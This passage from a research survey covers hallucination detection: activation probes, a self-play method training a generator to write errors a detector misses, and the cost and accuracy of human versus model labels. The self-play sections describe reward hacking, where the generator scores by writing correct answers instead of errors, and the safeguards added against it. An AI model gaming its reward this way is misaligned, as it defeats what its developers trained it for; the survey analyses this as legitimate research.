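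Ordinary mistakes vary in how well a model's internal activations can be used to correct or detect them. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated questions that a model consistently failed from questions that it could answer but got wrong when the wording of the prompt changed. Steering the model's activations towards the truth removed up to 22% of the errors that the model had the knowledge to avoid, but less than 8% of the others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concluded that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Only one kind of hallucination in that study formed a distinct group that a detector could reliably find.

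### Probes trained on ordinary mistakes

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, compared the two kinds of training data. They trained some probes on errors that Llama 2 13B had made in ordinary use and others on errors that people or ChatGPT had created by editing a text or its source, then tested both on errors from ordinary use. The table gives the probes' F1 scores and the score from flagging outputs at random at the most favourable rate.

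| Task | Trained on ordinary errors | Trained on edited errors | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edited errors did no better than chance, although it scored 0.99 on edited errors. The edited set was smaller than the ordinary one for summaries but the same size for the other two tasks.

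Training probes on the wrong kind of error hurt them much more than changing which model read the text. CH-Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between probes trained on the activations of a smaller and a larger Llama 2 model reading the same outputs. So PALE's use of activations from a model that only reads the answers is probably not its main weakness.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes probes trained on models' own long answers to factual questions. The models were prompted to include as many names, dates and other details as possible, which made errors more likely without requesting them. Claude then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and one trained together with LoRA adapters reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy,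 which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

Training on long answers was important because probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. PALE trains and tests only on question answering, so its results provide little evidence about long answers.

The hard part of this approach is labelling the errors rather than writing them. In a check with planted mistakes, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct details. When set to flag 10% of the correct details, the best probes still missed about 30% of the hallucinated ones.

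Activations may also add less than these scores suggest. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) added hidden states to a strong detector built from output-side information. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A developer who can see only a model's output may therefore lose little on open-ended questions if the detector uses that output well.

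## Training the generator against the detector

Prompting a generator, steering it or withholding evidence from it leaves the generator unchanged while the detector trains on its errors. As the detector improves, those errors become too easy for it to learn much from. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also train the generator, rewarding it for errors that the detector sometimes misses. Their method added one to two points of F1 to detectors already trained on human labels. Because a generator can most easily get past a detector by writing a correct answer, the method also needs careful checks that the generator's outputs contain errors.

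### Why a fixed generator stops helping

Suppose a detector catches 60% of a generator's errors before training and 99% afterwards. It would then miss only 10 of 1,000 new errors from the same generator, leaving few missed errors to train on. MiniCheck and FaithLens both have this limit because their training data is complete before detector training begins.

A partial remedy is to train on the hardest errors last. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) sorted hallucinated answers from HaluEval and MedHallu, a medical dataset, by how well supported MiniCheck rated them, then trained detectors on the least convincing first. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, F1 rose from 0.499 to 0.759 on MedHallu, but only from 0.726 to 0.753 on HaluEval. The order depends on which answers are hard for MiniCheck, and these may not be the ones that are hard for the new detector.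 The method also has no harder examples to offer once the detector can catch the hardest answers in the pool.

### Two copies of one model

Hallucination Self-Play starts with two copies of the same language model. One becomes the detector and the other the generator.

1. The researchers give the detector its initial training with RAGTruth's human labels.
2. They freeze the detector and train the generator. It receives a question from HotpotQA with the relevant passages, and an instruction to write a "plausible but incorrect answer". The detector's verdicts determine its reward.
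3. They freeze the generator and have it write new answers. They keep the ones that earn a positive reward and label them all "hallucinated".
4. They add faithful answers and train the detector on the mixture, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the improved detector.

Each training stage uses 10,000 samples. The two copies never share weights after the start, so they influence each other only through the generated text and the rewards.

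### The generator's reward

The fine-tuning described so far trains a model to imitate examples, but nobody has a collection of errors that are hard for this particular detector to catch. Reinforcement learning works without examples. The model writes its own outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

A score means little unless one knows what is normal for the question. Some older methods train another model to estimate this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Each answer gets an advantage:

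advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Yang and colleagues use groups of eight.

The detector judges each answer several times. The generator's reward is the share of tries in which the detector misses the error, except that an answer whose error it misses every time earns 0. Here is how this would work for a group of four answers, each judged ten times.

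| Answer | Detector catches it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 times in 10 | 0.7 | +1.30 |
| B | 5 times in 10 | 0.5 | +0.65 |
| C | 10 times in 10 | 0 | −0.97 |
| D | Never | 0 | −0.97 |

The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.31, so answer A's advantage is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.31, or about 1.3. The generator will write more answers like A and B.

D earns nothing even though it fooled the detector completely, partly because the detector also trains by GRPO. If the detector misses an error on every try, all its verdicts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and it learns nothing from that example. The rule follows *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model sets itself programming tasks and earns nothing for setting tasks that it always or never solves.

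The other reason is specific to hallucination. In *Absolute Zero*, a computer runs the code to find the right answer, so a task that the model never solves is at worst too hard. A computer can't check an answer about history by running code, so if the detector calls the answer faithful ten times out of ten, the most likely explanation may be that it is faithful.

### How a correct answer earns a reward

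One of the paper's prompts uses a question about Claude-Auguste Lamy, who discovered the element thallium independently of an English chemist. The question is when the English chemist died. The chemist was William Crookes, who died in 1919.

The generator is supposed to give a wrong year, but if it gives the correct one, "1919", the answer still gets the label "hallucinated". Each time the detector correctly calls that answer faithful, the reward formula counts a miss. This is reward hacking: the model raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. The rule about answers that are never caught only partly prevents it. If the detector wrongly flags the correct answer once in ten tries, that answer earns 0.9, more than the subtle error in answer A.

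Yang and colleagues therefore reward an answer only if it omits the correct answer, allowing for aliases and abbreviations, or names an entity (such as a person or place) that the source doesn't mention.

These tests can miss replies that avoid the question. For example, "Lamy discovered thallium independently from William Crookes, a prominent English chemist" passes the first test because it doesn't contain "1919", but it isn't false. A third safeguard uses a language model to identify such trivial replies and penalises them.

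Each safeguard can still go wrong, as these invented cases show.

| Safeguard | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer is missing | Asked whether thallium's discoverers came from different countries (correct answer: "yes"), the generator writes "Lamy was French and Crookes was English." | The reply is right but doesn't contain "yes", so it may enter the data as a hallucination. |
| A new entity appears | "Crookes, who was from England, died in 1919." The source says only "English chemist". | The reply is faithful, but a literal comparison would treat "England" as new. |
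| Trivial replies lose reward | "Lamy discovered thallium independently of Humphry Davy." | The reply is false, but it gives no year, so the generator is penalised for evasion. |

The tests also discourage some useful errors. "Crookes, a French chemist, died in 1919" contains the correct answer, and its only false detail, "French", already appears in the source as a description of Lamy. The generator would get no reward for this sentence, although chatbots do make this kind of mistake.

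### What happens without the safeguards

Yang and colleagues removed the safeguards in turn and tested each version on 500 questions kept out of training. They also read ten replies from each version.

| Version | Replies with a positive reward | Average reward of those replies | Hallucinated, out of ten read |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 91 | 0.288 | 9 |
| No penalty for trivial replies | 277 | 0.333 | 7 |
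| Neither of the two tests | 500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| No safeguards | 500 | 1.000 | 0 |

Without the two tests, the generator stopped producing errors and wrote faithful answers, which earned the full reward of 1.000. That doesn't fit the reward formula, which gives 0 to an answer the detector never catches. The rule apparently didn't apply in these runs, so they don't show how much protection it gives by itself.

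The case for the trivial-reply penalty is weaker. It rests on a difference of two replies out of ten, and the penalty reduced the usable data by two thirds. If the rates in the small samples held, the version without the penalty would have produced about 194 real hallucinations and the full version about 82. The experiment measured only the data, not whether a detector would do better with more data and more label noise.

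Even with every safeguard, only 18% of the generator's replies were usable, so producing 5,000 hallucinated examples would take more than 27,000 attempts. The average reward of 0.288 means that the detector already caught the usable errors about 71% of the time.

Mathematics allows stricter checks. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to insert wrong steps into mathematical solutions and a critic to find them. To confirm that an altered step was wrong, they had another model finish the solution several times from both the original step and the altered one. They accepted the error only if the original step led to the right result at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. The generator's success rate at producing such errors rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over training. When they stopped counting failed attempts against the generator, the rate fell to 12.1%.

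*Hallucination Self-Play* says it penalizes replies that fail both tests, but these replies earn 0, the same as an error that the detector always catches. Under GRPO, a reward of 0 counts against a reply only if others in its group earn more. If the detector always catches the errors in seven replies and the eighth is faithful, all eight earn 0 and the generator learns nothing from the group. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), another study of mathematical steps, gives the generator −1 for a correct step, 0 for a caught error and +1 for an uncaught one, so a correct step always ranks below a caught error.

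Checking what enters the training data may matter more than refining the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write small programs and predict their output. When they admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 under every reward they tried. When they admitted every program, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every reward. In one series of runs, the model's reward began to diverge from its real accuracy when 5% of the programs that failed the check were let in, although its test scores held up until the share was much larger. Yang and colleagues' tests compare words and names instead of running code, so they are bound to let in some faulty examples too.

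### The faithful half

For the faithful examples, Yang and colleagues prompt the original, untrained model to answer HotpotQA questions using only the passages, and filter its answers against the reference answers. They don't use the reference answers as examples because these are much shorter than a model's normal replies, which would create the same length gap that spoiled HaluEval.

The filter is imperfect. "Crookes died in Paris in 1919" matches the reference answer, so it could enter the data as faithful even if the source doesn't mention Paris. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some noise remains and consider it acceptable.

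The faithful and hallucinated answers could still differ in style. The prompt for hallucinated answers forbids copying sentences from the passages, while the prompt for faithful ones requires strict adherence to them, so a detector might learn to treat close copying as a sign of faithfulness. An adaptive generator has an advantage over HaluEval's prompts here. If the detector relies on a habit in the generator's writing, replies without that habit will fool it more often and receive a higher reward, so the next round of training should weaken the shortcut. This prediction is based on how the reward works, as the experiments don't measure style.

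### Results on RAGTruth

Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of detector, one that gives its verdict directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The table gives F1 for hallucinated responses on RAGTruth's three tasks.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Restaurant descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, human labels | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
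| The same after one round of self-play | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, human labels | 74.2 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 77.3 |
| The same after one round of self-play | 74.8 | 68.8 | 91.6 | 78.4 |
| **With reasoning** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B, initial training | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
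| Self-play, round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason | 62.3 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 74.5 |

One round of self-play raised the Qwen detector's score by 1.6 points and the Llama detector's by 1.1. Both gains came from questions and summaries, and neither detector improved noticeably on restaurant descriptions.

With ordinary training on human labels, and no reasoning or self-play, the Qwen model beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, by more than four points. The paper emphasizes the reasoning detector, which uses the same Qwen model and nearly matched GPT-4o. After three rounds of self-play, the reasoning detector scored 4.6 points below the simpler one. Some users may accept the lower score to get its explanations, but a developer who only wants verdicts would do better to start with training on human labels.

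The gains also shrank, from 0.9 points in the second round to 0.5 in the third. About three quarters of the reasoning detector's lead over reinforcement learning on human labels comes from restaurant descriptions, which is surprising because self-play used only questions and answers. Much of this seems to come from flagging more readily. Recall there rose from 61.1% to 77.2%, while precision fell from 88.3% to 86.1%. At the corpus's overall rate of hallucination, flagging every restaurant description would give about the same F1, but with many more false alarms.

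### Fixed and adaptive generators compared

The third model was Qwen3-4B, which Yang and colleagues count as a separate family from Qwen2.5. They tested it on the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact, using the cleaned version from *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) that Si and colleagues also used. They also trained a second detector for the same amount of time with a generator that never changed. The scores are average macro F1.

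| Generator | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained each round | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

In the first round, the adaptive generator was only half a point better than the fixed one. In the second round, the fixed generator made the detector much worse, lowering its score on one set of news summaries from 76.7 to 58.1.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the changing generator and not from extra training. That seems right, but training with a fixed generator could be stopped before the detector breaks down. Stopping after one round gives 83.3, so the practical benefit of adapting the generator is about 1.1 points. Individual scores also varied a lot between rounds. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the self-play detector's score went from 76.4 to 72.7 and then to 79.8.

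Wrong labels are one possible reason why easy examples would do harm instead of merely teaching nothing. GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ, so once the detector reliably catches the fixed generator's real errors, those examples no longer contribute to training. A larger share of the remaining examples may then be faithful answers labeled "hallucinated", in which case the detector would be learning mostly from labeling errors.

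In *SPC*, Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall. Their critic's score dropped from 76.8 to 72.0 after further training on errors from a generator that fooled it only 13.2% of the time. They suspected overfitting. When they instead collected errors by running the generator against an older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, the score rose to 77.7.

*RADAR* (2026), which trains a fake-news generator against a detector, includes a control that could narrow down the cause. It compares its method with training the detector on fixed data, either 500 fake articles in each of five rounds or all 2,500 at once. If Yang and colleagues' fixed data did no harm when the detector trained on it all at once, the cause would be training in rounds.

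FaithLens still scores higher than the self-play detector on LLM-AggreFact. Yang and colleagues compare their detector's 84.4 with FaithLens's published average of 86.4, but that average also includes HoVer. On the same eleven datasets that Yang and colleagues used, Si and colleagues' scores average 86.8 for FaithLens, 86.4 for GPT-5.2 and 81.2 for MiniCheck. FaithLens is twice the size of the self-play detector and learned from DeepSeek's explanations.

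### What still comes from people

The paper describes its method as working "without external supervision". This means that no stronger model supplies labels or explanations, but it doesn't rule out human labels.

The verdict-only detectors trained on RAGTruth's human labels before self-play began. The reasoning detectors used the labels less directly. Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its reasoning about RAGTruth's responses, and the researchers kept the attempts whose verdicts matched the labels. (They reused this reasoning to start the smaller Qwen3-4B, so the Qwen3-4B detector did learn from another model.) The method also draws on human knowledge through HotpotQA's reference answers, which it uses to check whether a hallucinated reply omits the correct answer and whether a faithful reply is right. A developer with only company documents would have to create questions and answers before using the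 method.

Human examples may also be needed to keep the errors realistic, because the generator is rewarded for errors that are hard to catch, whether or not a model would ever make them. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that realism mattered when they trained one model both to plant programming bugs and to fix them. The planted bugs became harder, but the model's ability to fix realistic bugs improved early and then declined, most of all for bugs that people had written or edited.

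They corrected the drift with 900 reference bugs from people and from models' ordinary mistakes. They rewarded the generator for writing bugs similar to these, and mixed the reference bugs into the fixer's training. With standard self-play, the fixer had repaired 29.1% of test bugs. Either change alone raised this to at most 30.9%, and both together raised it to 36.1%. Even 50 reference bugs helped. Yang and colleagues could easily try the same with hallucinations, since RAGTruth already contains thousands of real ones.

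## How machine-made labels compare with human annotation

Hallucination Self-Play began with RAGTruth's human labels, and most of the other methods also depend on people at some stage, even if only to test the finished detector. In the studies that report prices, producing a labelled example with a language model cost between a twelfth and a sixty-sixth as much as having people label one. Models also agree with people roughly as well as people agree with each other. This agreement is weaker evidence for the quality of machine labels than it seems, because people make many mistakes on this task and the main comparisons favour either the models or the people.

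### How people label hallucinations

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects and paid them $25 an hour. The annotators saw each source alongside six models' responses to it. They marked every hallucinated span and classified it as either a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as either evident or subtle. Two people labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation with human labels this detailed.

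The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time. Some of that is luck. Since 43.1% of the responses contained one, two people guessing at that rate would agree on 0.431² + 0.569² = 51% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.918 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.83, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed only 78.8% of the time on which words were wrong.

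SHROOM's process was quicker and less selective. Mickus and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required only that they were fluent in English and had not taken part in an earlier pilot. Five people judged each output, answering yes or no to whether the reference supported all the information in it. The fastest took about ten seconds per output. The organisers reviewed 200 of the judgements, including those of the five fastest annotators, and could think of a reason for every one.

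The annotators' majority vote decided each output's label, so a three-to-two vote counted as much as a unanimous one. A second score, used to break ties between teams, measured how well each detector's probabilities followed the share of annotators who had called each output a hallucination.

Five annotators voted on each SHROOM item, which gives ten pairs of annotators. Four of those pairs agree when the vote is three to two, six when it is four to one, and all ten when it is unanimous. About 30% of the votes were three to two, so overall agreement between pairs was somewhere between 54% (if all the other votes were four to one) and 82% (if they were all unanimous). Both figures are well below RAGTruth's 91.8%.

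### A blue tie

Careful readers can disagree about whether a paraphrase is faithful. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, the reference is "my tie is the color of the sky" and the output is "my tie is blue". They consider the output faithful because a reader can infer it from the reference. But the sky is often grey, so an annotator who asks whether the reference guarantees a blue tie could reasonably answer no. Both readers understand the sentences but differ over how much ordinary knowledge counts as support, which a yes-or-no question about support doesn't specify.

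When an output adds common knowledge that its source doesn't contain, the majority label depends partly on who votes. Suppose 60% of all readers would call the output a hallucination. A panel of five would give it that label 68% of the time, and two separate panels would agree on a label only 57% of the time. A rule about common knowledge would make the labels more consistent, but using more careful annotators wouldn't help much. Niu and colleagues wrote similar rules for some of their disputed cases. For example, if a restaurant's record leaves the outdoor seating field empty, a response that says the restaurant has no outdoor seating counts as a hallucination.

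### What a label costs

Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $0.008 for each GPT-4 rewrite and $0.20 for people to label each answer. Rykov and colleagues paid about $535 for GPT-4o to label all of PsiloQA, and roughly estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost $3,000. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) spent $2,310 on having GPT-4 write answers in 30 languages and insert errors into them, then $4,581 on people to find the errors in five of those languages. Their dataset, MFAVA, extends the English dataset FAVA and is named after it.

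| Data | Machine cost per example | Human cost per example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot dialogues | 0.8 cents to write a labelled answer | 20 cents to label an answer | 25 |
| PsiloQA and RAGTruth | 0.8 cents to label an answer | 51 cents to label an answer | 66 |
| MFAVA | 26 cents to write an answer and insert errors | $3.05 to label an answer | 12 |

The second row divides $535 by PsiloQA's 70,044 samples and $3,000 by RAGTruth's 5,934 answers to questions. The third assumes 300 answers per language.

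The $3,000 is probably too low. At $25 an hour, it buys 120 hours, which gives each of the two annotators a little over three and a half minutes per page. A page with one source and six answers has about 960 words, so reading it once would leave no time to compare the answers with the source.

These figures all exclude some costs. The 0.8 cents per rewrite doesn't cover the chatbot's original answer, prompt design, or checking. Checking matters because about a quarter of the rewrites had the wrong label, but paying a person 20 cents to check each one would eliminate the saving. PsiloQA's $535 covers only marking the spans, not writing the questions, running 24 models to answer them, filtering the results, or checking a sample by hand. The RAGTruth estimate excludes the cost of generating the responses.

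MFAVA's figure for the cost of human annotation is by far the highest and also the most complete, since it includes the recruitment platform's fees. Annotators earned $14 an hour checking long answers against Wikipedia, and many who passed the screening test left because the work was so demanding.

### GPT-4o against three annotators

To check PsiloQA's labels, Rykov and colleagues had three people with master's degrees mark the hallucinated spans in 100 English samples.

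| Comparison | Average precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 80.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o with the annotators combined | 84.3% | 71.0% |

The two rows measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, even though GPT-4o appears better than a human annotator by one measure and worse by the other. The first row averages over pairs of individual annotators, while the second compares GPT-4o with the combined labels of all three. For overlap, the combined labels include every character that any annotator marked.

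Suppose an answer says Lillian Richter "was born in 1932", and the three annotators mark "1932", "in 1932" and "born in 1932". Measured in characters, their marks overlap with each other by 50% on average. If GPT-4o marks "1932", its average overlap with each annotator is 63%, but its overlap with everything they marked combined is only 4/12, or 33%. GPT-4o would score worse than the annotators even though it agrees with them more than they agree with each other. The combined reference for average precision probably favors GPT-4o instead, because averaging three people's marks reduces the effect of individual differences. A fairer test would compare GPT-4o with each annotator separately.

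With 100 samples, the margin of error is almost 10 points, which is larger than either gap. The result suggests only that GPT-4o marks English spans about as consistently as these annotators did. The annotators followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, so any flaw in those instructions would have affected both sets of labels.

### Annotators who agreed with GPT-4

On average, annotators in the MFAVA study agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another. They saw the relevant Wikipedia article and the altered answer, but not GPT-4's marks.

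Part of this result comes from how Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose the annotators and their labels. Candidates first labelled ten samples, and only those who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4 could continue. All five annotators in each language then labelled the same 50 answers. For those answers, the final dataset uses the labels of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4. The screening was a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it also excluded anyone who had good reasons to disagree with GPT-4.

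GPT-4 also had a different job here from GPT-4o's in PsiloQA. It had inserted the errors, so its marks were closer to an answer key than to a judgement. If there are ten planted errors and two annotators each find seven at random, each annotator's overlap with the key is 70%. On average, both annotators find about five of the nine errors that either one finds, so their overlap with each other is only about 54%. Annotators who miss errors independently agree better with a correct key than with each other. The key is incomplete, though, because it doesn't mark mistakes that GPT-4 made by accident while writing the answer.

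### Agreement and correctness

Labels that two human annotators agree on are more reliable, but they can still be wrong. After two rounds of training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If the annotators had made their mistakes independently on a simple choice between two labels, agreed labels would have been right about 92% of the time, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes.

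In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used models to look for mistakes in published human labels. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets and used four models, each with four prompts, to label whether the text matched its source. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers relabeled the example without seeing either label.

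| Dataset | Task | Disputed labels, out of 160 | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 55 | 34 |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 28 | 13 |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 |

The original labels were wrong in 84 of the 182 disputes, and the models were wrong in the other 98. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, though, the original labels were wrong over two thirds of the time. BEGIN had the highest error rate, with about a fifth of its labels wrong. Its annotators had rejected the reply "She is the nominee in 2016", although the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president that year. Zhang and colleagues tested their rewrites on BEGIN, so some of the detector judgments counted as errors there may have been correct.

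These are minimum error rates, because the researchers didn't recheck labels that the models agreed with. Untrained workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk had a κ of only 0.07 on 400 of the same examples. The two researchers' κ on disputed examples rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after discussion, usually because one had seen an inconsistency that the other had missed. GPT-4's answers to four differently worded prompts had a κ of 0.71, but a model that repeated the same mistake every time would also have a high κ.

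People and models seem to make different kinds of labeling errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 cases in which revised labels differ from RAGTruth's originals. In 676 of them, the original annotators marked nothing, while the revision marks at least one span. Many of the newly marked errors are easy to overlook. For example, one source reports that 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, but the response says 100 passengers and 5 crew.

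Models tend to flag too much as hallucinated. In *LEMON* (2026), the researchers checked Qwen2.5-32B's labels on 90 responses to RAGTruth's tasks and found many false alarms but few clear misses. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to check RAGTruth's responses, it caught 97.9% of the hallucinated ones, but the annotators had found no hallucinations in more than half of the responses it flagged. Given the revised labels, some of those false alarms may have been real errors. A reasonable way to combine the two is to have a model mark suspicious spans and a person judge each one, so the person doesn't have to search for them.

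### Three jobs for human labels

Human labels can help to start a generator, train a detector or test it. The methods described so far need them for different jobs.

| Method | Starting the generator | Training the detector | Testing the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLANTIS's prompted errors | A few worked examples | None | The competition's labelled answers |
| SmurfCat's adapters | 1,017 labelled outputs | None | 3,000 outputs with five votes each |
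| Rewritten chatbot answers | None | None | 402 rated answers |
| Error patterns with style matching | Three patterns with demonstrations | None | None; all test errors were synthetic |
| PsiloQA | None | None | Human-labelled sets such as Mu-SHROOM |
| MiniCheck | None | 21,000 examples from ANLI | Ten human-labelled datasets |
| Activation steering | 228 unfaithful answers, plus faithful ones | 2,735 faithful answers | RAGTruth's test answers |
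| Hallucination Self-Play | RAGTruth's labels, through the detector that rewards the generator | RAGTruth's labels | RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact |

Human labels are hardest to replace with machine-made ones in testing. In the MFAVA study, a detector trained on errors inserted by GPT-4 had an average F1 over five languages of 83 when GPT-4 supplied the test labels and 65 when people did. The answers in both tests came from the same collection, so the detector had evidently learned how GPT-4 marks the start and end of an error, in addition to whatever it had learned about errors themselves.

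The choice of test labels also changed the study's estimates of how often models hallucinate. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues corrected the number of words a detector flags for the detector's own mistakes:

estimated rate = (precision × flagged words) / (recall × all words)

If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 German words, the estimated hallucination rate is 10.4% using GPT-4's labels (precision 91.6%, recall 87.8%) and 7.9% using human labels (precision 58.2%, recall 74.1%). Obaid ul Islam and colleagues relied on GPT-4's labels for the 25 languages without human labels, citing a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of estimates. But both sets are calculated from the same counts of flagged words, so they would correlate to some extent however bad the labels were.

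Human test labels also have to be accurate. After Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels, GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, while a detector trained on uncorrected labels fell from second place to eighth among nine models. Some of GPT-4's gain came from the correction method, because GPT-4 was one of the four models used to select labels for rechecking, and a label could only change to match their combined prediction. GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the four, still rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

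Testing a detector requires few labels. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, 400 to within 5, and 1,000 to within 3. At 20 cents each, 1,000 labels cost $200.

Training a detector can take thousands of labeled examples. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a small DeBERTa detector trained on 2,100 HaluEval examples caught almost nothing, with an F1 of 0.01. With 5,300 examples, its F1 reached 0.70. At Zhang and colleagues' prices, 5,300 examples would cost about $1,060 to label by hand and $42 to generate. HaluEval is unusually easy to learn because the length of an answer often reveals whether it is hallucinated, so a detector might need more examples to learn subtler errors.

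### A few human examples among many generated ones

Developers can combine human-made and machine-made training data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human-made training examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5. Four of their eight datasets were for tasks very close to hallucination detection, such as fact verification, where a model decides whether a text supports a claim.

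On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little harm to performance, but replacing the last 10% lowered it considerably. With 5,000 training examples in total, models trained on a set that included 125 human examples reliably did better than models trained on a fully synthetic set. The result also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

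Ashok and May then estimated how many synthetic examples would improve performance as much as 200 human ones. They fitted a curve in which performance grows with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic data, so each doubling of the data produces the same gain. For example, if each doubling raises accuracy by two points, and adding 200 human examples to 3,000 synthetic ones raises it by four, then the human examples are equivalent to two doublings, from 3,000 to 12,000, or 9,000 more synthetic examples.

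The number of synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones varied widely between datasets. On FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, it averaged 1,155, or about 6 per human example. On WANLI it was 17,671, or about 88 each. WANLI may be the better guide for hallucination detection, because a language model wrote its examples and people then revised and labelled them. In the cost comparisons above, human labels were 12, 25 and 66 times as expensive as machine-made examples. Human labels are the better buy at all three prices if each is worth 88 synthetic examples, but at none of them if each is worth 6. This comparison applies only to adding a few human labels to a large synthetic set.

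The source of the human examples also matters. When Ashok and May tested models on a dataset that they hadn't trained on, more synthetic data still meant lower accuracy, but the first few human examples no longer made a special difference. SmurfCat's experience with PAWS shows that human labels made for another purpose can still help in large numbers. But a developer who can afford only 200 labels should probably get them for outputs of the system that the detector will check.

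## Do detectors trained on invented errors catch real ones?

Most of the methods so far train detectors on errors that somebody arranged. There is a simple argument against relying on such detectors:

1. A detector learns to find the kinds of error in its training data.
2. Invented errors differ from the errors that models make in ordinary use.
3. A high score on invented errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work in use.

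Early studies of summaries and translations supported both premises. A 2026 study of peer reviews found much better transfer to real errors, but more than nine in ten of its detector's flags were false alarms, mainly because real errors were rare. This rarity is a problem even when invented errors closely resemble real ones.

### Early tests on summaries and translations

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on two kinds of invented error. They made some by using rules to change a name, number or pronoun in a correct summary. For the others, they took a paraphrasing model's low-ranked outputs and assumed these contained mistakes. They tested the detectors on summaries that real systems had written for two news datasets. CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while an XSum summary condenses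 the whole article into one new sentence. For comparison, they also trained detectors on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Invented errors | Real CNN/Daily Mail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented errors | Over 90% | 64–77% | 51–54% |
| Human-labelled XSum summaries | – | 55.9% | Up to 78.7% |

On XSum, the detectors trained on invented errors were barely better than guessing. The rules used to invent those errors mostly distort facts from the article, whereas XSum systems often add new ones. A developer could not have seen this problem from the scores on invented errors.

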